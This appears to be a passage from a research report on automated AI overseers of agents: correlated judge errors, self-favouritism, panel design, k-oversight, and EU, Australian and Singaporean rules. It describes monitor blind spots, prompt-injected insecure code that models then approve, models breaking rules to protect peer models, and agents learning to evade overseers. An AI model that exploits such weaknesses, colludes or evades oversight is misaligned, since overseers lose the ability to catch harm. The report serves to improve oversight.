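Those models are now old, but a test of newer ones gave a similar result. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This implies that when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The example with a 55% miss rate is therefore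 plausible.

Part of this overlap may come from errors in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, all the good judges seem to make the same mistake. If 3% of the keys were wrong, they would account for more than a third of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed their results, but they tested this on much weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Wrong keys could also partly explain why similarity rises with accuracy.

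The cause of the real overlap is unclear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from three companies made similar forecasting errors, and suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preferences, the models' errors became slightly less alike.

None of these exams measures how often an overseer would approve a similar agent's harmful actions. A reviewer looking at a single action may immediately see something that an agent deep in a long task overlooks. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's sample from its own agents. A cause shared with those agents can therefore explain misses on at most 17% of the sample, although the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

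### Leniency towards its own work

An overseer that can recognise an error may still excuse it because the work is its own. Research in 2024 found that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Another study that year proposed a simpler explanation, that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, including their own.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied agents' actions rather than text, having ten models rate code changes and actions such as sending an email. The models rated an action either in a new conversation, where it was presented as a user's submission, or in the conversation where they had just taken it. In new conversations, the ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). When a model wrote code and rated it in the same response, the AUROC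 fell to 0.89, mainly because the model overrated failing code.

The effect on security was larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that a prompt injection had led them to write. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document a risk of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

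Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias arose when the model's own work appeared earlier in the conversation, so developers can largely avoid it by moving the review to a new one. Developers can easily miss the bias if they test a self-reviewing agent on other agents' work, and they would then think the agent a far better reviewer than it is. When Khullar and colleagues gave a model another model's code to rate, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the format that caused the bias.

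Anthropic tested its models for favouritism by telling them that Claude had written a transcript. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism. The result is encouraging, but the test relied on a stated label, which also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. In other studies, cited in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), labels did shift models' verdicts, often without any mention in the models' reasoning.

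AI judges can also favour responses from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and never let a model judge its own text. Because a judge that often prefers its own family may only be recognising better work, the study compared how much support each family's responses received from their own family's judge and from the other three judges. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. About three fifths of the effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for how predictable the judge found each response, which supports the explanation that judges favour familiar text.

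*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, is the closest test to real oversight of agents. AI judges scored about 3,700 transcripts of customer-service agents on a 7-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 generally scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. The researchers attribute this to Opus favouring its own family, but the comparison alone can't rule out that GPT-5.5 was too hard on Claude agents or that both judges were biased. The ranking of agents hardly changed with the judge, but 0.75 points could easily move an agent across a pass mark.

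Judges don't favour their own model families in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found no strong pattern of such favouritism. A clear rubric may leave less room for it than a general question about quality. METR's investigation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol examined transcripts from its own model family, can't settle whether judges favour their own families, because no other model read the same transcripts. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study audits within one company.

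### Which second opinion helps

Using an overseer from another developer should reduce favouritism, and Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking a judge's pass marks against a model from another family. But it does much less to reduce shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' rate of matching wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while a typical difference in either model's accuracy changed it by more than 5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference in shared error between related and unrelated models when small models estimated quantities.

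A weaker model overlaps less with the agent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between leading models and small open ones, it was only 0.07. But small models also make many more errors. The study's averages imply roughly the following for a second judge that checks a leading model's choices:

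| Second judge | Wrong choices it misses | Right choices it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, same developer | 48% | 8% |
| Leading model, another developer | 48% | 6% |
| Small open model | 43% | 33% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The coin's errors are completely independent of the agent's, but it is useless as an overseer. The small model misses slightly fewer errors than a leading one, but it objects to a third of the correct choices, which would overwhelm anyone reading its alarms. A weak model is also less able to deceive its owners or conspire with the agent, which is a reason to add one as a cheap first filter, with something more accurate behind it to sort out the false alarms. Choosing an overseer from a different developer may not be enough to prevent conspiracy, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models from several companies would break rules to protect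 another model.

Adding more overseers quickly stops helping when their errors are correlated. The correction for repeated runs of the same attack scenario in auto mode's tests also works for judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

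The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about 22 points below the prediction for independent judges and no better than its best member. On another dataset, the best member scored 84% and the panel 78%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Some items may be ambiguous enough for the models' answer to be defensible, but panels also underperform on questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

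Bodhwani and colleagues found the same with agents. In 87 comparisons between agents with nearly equal success rates, the best judge scored the worse agent higher 27 times. Averaging the scores of four judges from two companies produced just as many errors, because the judges tended to make the same ones. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close halved the error rate on the rest. An overseer could similarly send close calls to a person, although this wouldn't catch its confident errors.

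A different kind of check, such as a fixed rule, removes more of the links between agent and overseer, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that it can miss new kinds of failure. A rule can also be narrow. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, a free check of whether the conversation had run to its end caught every conversation that was cut short. But it missed 96.5% of the 1,485 failures, because those conversations ended normally with the customer's task undone.

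Giving the overseer different evidence is more broadly useful. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that overseers of payments fail together when they read the same evidence, and that separate records and a fixed-rule check help. In the customer-service study, judges that rated only how the conversation felt to the customer could hardly tell success from failure, and a panel of three people asked about satisfaction had the same problem. Judges that also saw the task and the agent's actions did much better. The two groups of judges also had different instructions, so access to evidence may not explain the whole improvement.

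A developer should start with review in a new conversation, because it costs almost nothing. Separate records and fixed limits should come next, because they don't depend on models differing from one another. A second developer's model is worth adding to guard against favouritism, if the company is willing to let a competitor's system read its transcripts. Adding more models of the same standard is the least useful option.

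Developers can also measure the overlap, using a set of the agent's past errors that were revealed by users or failed tests rather than by the overseer. Suppose the overseer misses 35 of 100 such errors, but only 10% of harmful actions by unrelated agents. Solving the earlier formula for *s* gives (0.35 − 0.10) / 0.90, so about 28% of this agent's errors have a cause that also makes the overseer miss them. Running several candidate overseers on the same 100 errors would show which one complements the agent best.

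### Arranging for several agents to be able to prevent harm

A designer can divide decisions so that more than one agent has the power to prevent harm, instead of adding a reviewer. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formalizes this idea. Under its definition, an agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point leading up to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. An arrangement has *k*-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least *k* agents responsible for it.

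Their main example has six factories and three lakes. The factories take turns, and each must dump one load of waste into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If one AI agent decides for all six, it can always spread the waste safely, so the arrangement has 1-oversight. But if that agent errs, nobody else can save the fish.

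Suppose one agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. The first agent can put one load in each lake. Only two of the last three factories can reach any given lake, so no lake will receive more than three loads, whatever the second agent does. The second agent can protect the fish in the same way. The fish can therefore die only if both agents fail to protect them, so this arrangement has 2-oversight.

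Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. Their algorithm finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. For example, no division gives 2-oversight when there are three factories, three lakes and fish that die from two loads.

An agent whose actions need an overseer's approval already has 2-oversight for those actions, because either the agent or the overseer can stop them. An overseer that only raises alarms doesn't count, because it can't block an action. But the definition ignores the downsides of caution, so an overseer that could prevent harm only by blocking everything would still count as responsible.

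Mohsen and Naumov argue that 2-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (*k* + 1)-oversight against *k* agents that collude. This holds as long as at least one of the responsible agents uses its power to prevent the harm. But the definition covers only whether an agent had a way to prevent the harm, not how likely it was to use it. Suppose each of two agents fails to prevent harm once in 100 cases. If their failures are independent, harm occurs once in 10,000 cases. If the second agent fails in half the cases where the first does, harm occurs once in 200, or 50 times as often, although the arrangement still has 2-oversight.

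Two copies of one model reading the same false record could satisfy the definition and still fail together nearly every time. The theorem helps a designer decide who should control which decision, but the designer still has to choose agents that differ in what they read and the mistakes they make.

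## What the law asks of an automated overseer

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Australian and Singaporean governments' guidance on AI agents requires an AI overseer to be as reliable as the agent it watches. The AI Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will require some overseers to be accurate, secure and subject to human control, but only in certain products and services where a failure could hurt people or damage property.

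Most of the Act's requirements apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Legislators drafted it before agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and the same is true of overseers.

### What counts as a safety component

The Act has no separate category for AI that watches other AI, so an overseer is most likely to become high-risk as a "safety component". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes, gives the current definition. A component of a product or of another AI system is a safety component if either of these is true:

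- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property.

The supplier's manuals, contracts and advertising determine the intended purpose. The second test depends on the consequences of failure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel isn't a safety purpose, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

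An overseer could pass either test. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal behaviour in a system, preventing that system from starting, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. It also counts false negatives (an overseer's misses) and false positives (its false alarms) as failures. But it doesn't count purely financial loss, reputational damage or mere inconvenience as endangerment.

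These draft guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### From safety component to high-risk system

A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product or service that the Act lists. One list covers products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and applies only if an outside body must assess the product. The other covers particular uses of AI, including in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

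The definition includes components of an AI system, but the lists don't include AI agents as such. An overseer that is the main safeguard on a powerful agent may therefore not count as high-risk if the agent works in an area that neither list covers.

Machinery and aircraft have their own rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to add requirements matching the Act's to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

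The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of listed products. No overseer has to meet the requirements yet.

A system already on the market before the requirements apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but a system used by a public authority must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for AI overseers, because companies often replace the underlying model, which would probably count as a significant change.

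### An overseer in a water network

Suppose an AI agent sets the pump speeds and chlorine doses in a city's water network, and an overseer reviews each command and blocks any that could burst a pipe or make the water unsafe. The overseer's purpose is to prevent physical harm, and water supply is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission treats a much simpler device, an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system, as a safety component.

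For the Act to apply, the government must also have designated the water company a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same overseer would not be high-risk at a small supplier without that status.

Whether an overseer counts as high-risk also depends on what it can do. The Commission's draft excludes robots that patrol heating plants, because they can detect a problem but cannot act on it. It also excludes a system that warns electricity operators of coming outages as one precaution among several. Yet it includes a system that detects anomalies in critical grid functions, and another that recognises loads too heavy for a weak bridge, although the bridge works without it. An overseer that blocks commands is therefore quite likely to be high-risk, while one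 that only raises alarms may or may not be. This distinction is odd, because a missed problem is just as dangerous when staff rely on alarms.

A supplier might also market the overseer as a cybersecurity product, since the Commission excludes tools for critical infrastructure that serve only cybersecurity. That exclusion could cover a tool that watches network traffic for intruders, but it should not cover an overseer that blocks dangerous pump commands whether they come from a hijacked agent or a mistake.

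The agent may be high-risk too. Under the July amendment, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if it is only meant to save electricity. The agent and the overseer would then face the same requirements. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the same standard of both.

The May draft excludes some systems that only improve efficiency, on the ground that separate systems handle safety. A supplier could argue that the overseer handles safety, so the agent needs no special care. Aviation rules allow a similar arrangement, but only if the monitor meets strict conditions, including independence from the system it watches. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include no such condition.

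### What a high-risk overseer must do

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it could mean for the water overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | The supplier sets a maximum miss rate for dangerous commands before testing |
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level, stated in the instructions | The water company can see the measured error rates |
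| Robustness | As much resilience as possible to errors and faults, including those from contact with other systems | The overseer copes with a broken sensor or a confused agent |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience to outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour | The supplier defends against planted text and tampered models |
| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | An operator can reverse a verdict or halt the process safely |

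None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold or calls for comparing the overseer with the agent. The supplier chooses how to measure accuracy, and that choice matters a great deal when harm is rare. In the earlier example, where 100 of a million actions are harmful, the overseer is right 99.0% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no harmful actions. A supplier should therefore have to state the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

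*Regulating AI Agents* argues that accuracy is a poor measure for agents, because many of their tasks have no single correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The objection is weaker for overseers, because some of their judgments have a definite answer, such as whether a command would push the pressure in a pipe above its limit. Testers can label such cases and count errors. Labelling is harder when an action is harmful only because the user didn't want it.

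The cybersecurity requirement covers most of the ways an outsider could corrupt an overseer, including poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not include the monitored agent. But suppliers must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include interaction with other AI systems. A careful supplier would therefore test whether the agent's messages can lead the overseer to approve something wrongly.

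If the agent is high-risk, people must be able to oversee it effectively, so an AI overseer can help them but cannot replace them entirely. The overseer is also high-risk, so people must be able to stop it. Stopping it must not leave the agent running unwatched, because the Act requires the stop to bring the system to a "safe state". The Act doesn't require a person to review every command, and judging by the approval rates in Claude Code, such a rule would probably achieve little.

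Outside bodies will not check most of this. Of the listed uses, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as face recognition. The supplier of a water overseer would assess its own product, though authorities could demand the evidence later.

### An overseer in an office

Suppose an accounting firm uses a coding agent to maintain its internal software, and an AI overseer approves the agent's commands. If the overseer approves a harmful command, the agent could delete client records or leak passwords. The damage might be very expensive, but it would be mainly financial and wouldn't endanger anyone's health. A court might conceivably treat deleted files as damaged property, but the overseer still would not be high-risk, because office software isn't on either list.

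The firm can therefore let this overseer replace human approval without showing that it meets any of the requirements in the table. Automated overseers have spread fastest in this situation, which the Act does least to regulate.

The answer could change if the supplier advertised the overseer for every kind of agent. The European Commission intends to treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the overseer guarding a power station. If a water company adapted an overseer meant for office use to control pumps, the company would take on the supplier's obligations.

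EU rules already apply to the models that overseers run on. Obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the code has them assess the risk of losing control of a model and consider whether it might collude with other AI systems, which is relevant to an overseer that might side with the agent. But a developer could assess the model thoroughly without finding out how often an overseer built on it misses a dangerous command.

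### Australia and Singapore

The Australian Government has added rules for agents to its technical standard for AI in public agencies. Agencies must continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its surroundings. Suggested things to watch for include drift from the agent's goals, injection attacks, poisoned memory and conflicts between agents. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central place where staff can see what every agent is doing. It may also respond to incidents automatically.

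The monitoring rules set no miss rate, security level or test for the control tower. The general AI standard still applies, so an agency that used AI as a monitor would presumably have to test it like any other AI system. If the monitor were an agent, the agency would have to monitor it too.

One Australian suggestion is that agencies may divide monitoring responsibilities to prevent "overlapping duties". That makes it clear who must respond to an alarm, but it could weaken oversight because it gives up the benefit of a second monitor with different evidence.

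Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework addresses organisations in general rather than government agencies. It recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance, requiring human approval at important checkpoints, and testing and monitoring agents throughout their use. Because it is voluntary, the framework does not require anyone to monitor an agent or prove that the monitor works. Australia's rules are stricter about whether monitoring happens, but they set almost as few requirements for its quality.

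### A safeguard built on the same technology

The lack of requirements for monitors worries critics who think automated oversight mainly protects the companies that use it. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls the practice "liability laundering". It argues that companies deploy unreliable AI that works too fast for people to check, then buy automated oversight built on the same kind of model and present its clean reports as proof of care. Regulators may accept the reports, partly because their own AI tools agree with them, even though nobody has checked whether the claims are true.

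The post compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for their own ratings. The comparison has some force because AI developers sell both agents and overseers, and Anthropic ran or arranged all the published tests of its own reviewer. Evidence that leading models share many of their errors also supports the post's warning that the overseer may fail along with the agent.

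Other parts of the argument are overstated. A single failure can't show that human review cannot work, but the post treats one law firm's filing of invented, AI-generated citations as conclusive proof. It also predicts that agents will learn to evade their overseers, because each alarm leads to adjustments that teach the agent what to avoid. That is a real danger if developers train agents on the overseer's verdicts, but they can choose not to.

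The usual defence of automated oversight is that human review alone cannot keep pace, and the post accepts this. It gives the example of a radiologist who signs off on a thousand AI readings per shift without really reviewing them. Slowing the AI to human speed would solve the problem, but the post predicts that no company will do so voluntarily while its competitors do not. It concludes that developers must make the underlying models reliable. One reader, Remy Wehrung, replied that what is missing is an open-source control layer, independent of the model developers, that relies on fixed checks instead of another model's judgement.

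Both proposals would help, but companies are already running agents, and an overseer that stops most dangerous commands is better than a person who approves nearly all of them. This defence justifies using automated overseers, but not treating an overseer's existence as evidence of safety, which is the post's main complaint.

The AI Act deals with part of that complaint. It places its duties on the companies that supply and use AI, so a supplier or user of a high-risk system can't escape those duties by pointing to an overseer's approval. Suppliers of high-risk overseers will also have to give their customers accuracy figures and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But most of these suppliers will assess themselves, and the office overseer's supplier doesn't have to provide any figures. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring any company that cites an overseer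 as a safeguard to disclose the overseer's error rates, measured by outsiders on cases the company did not choose.
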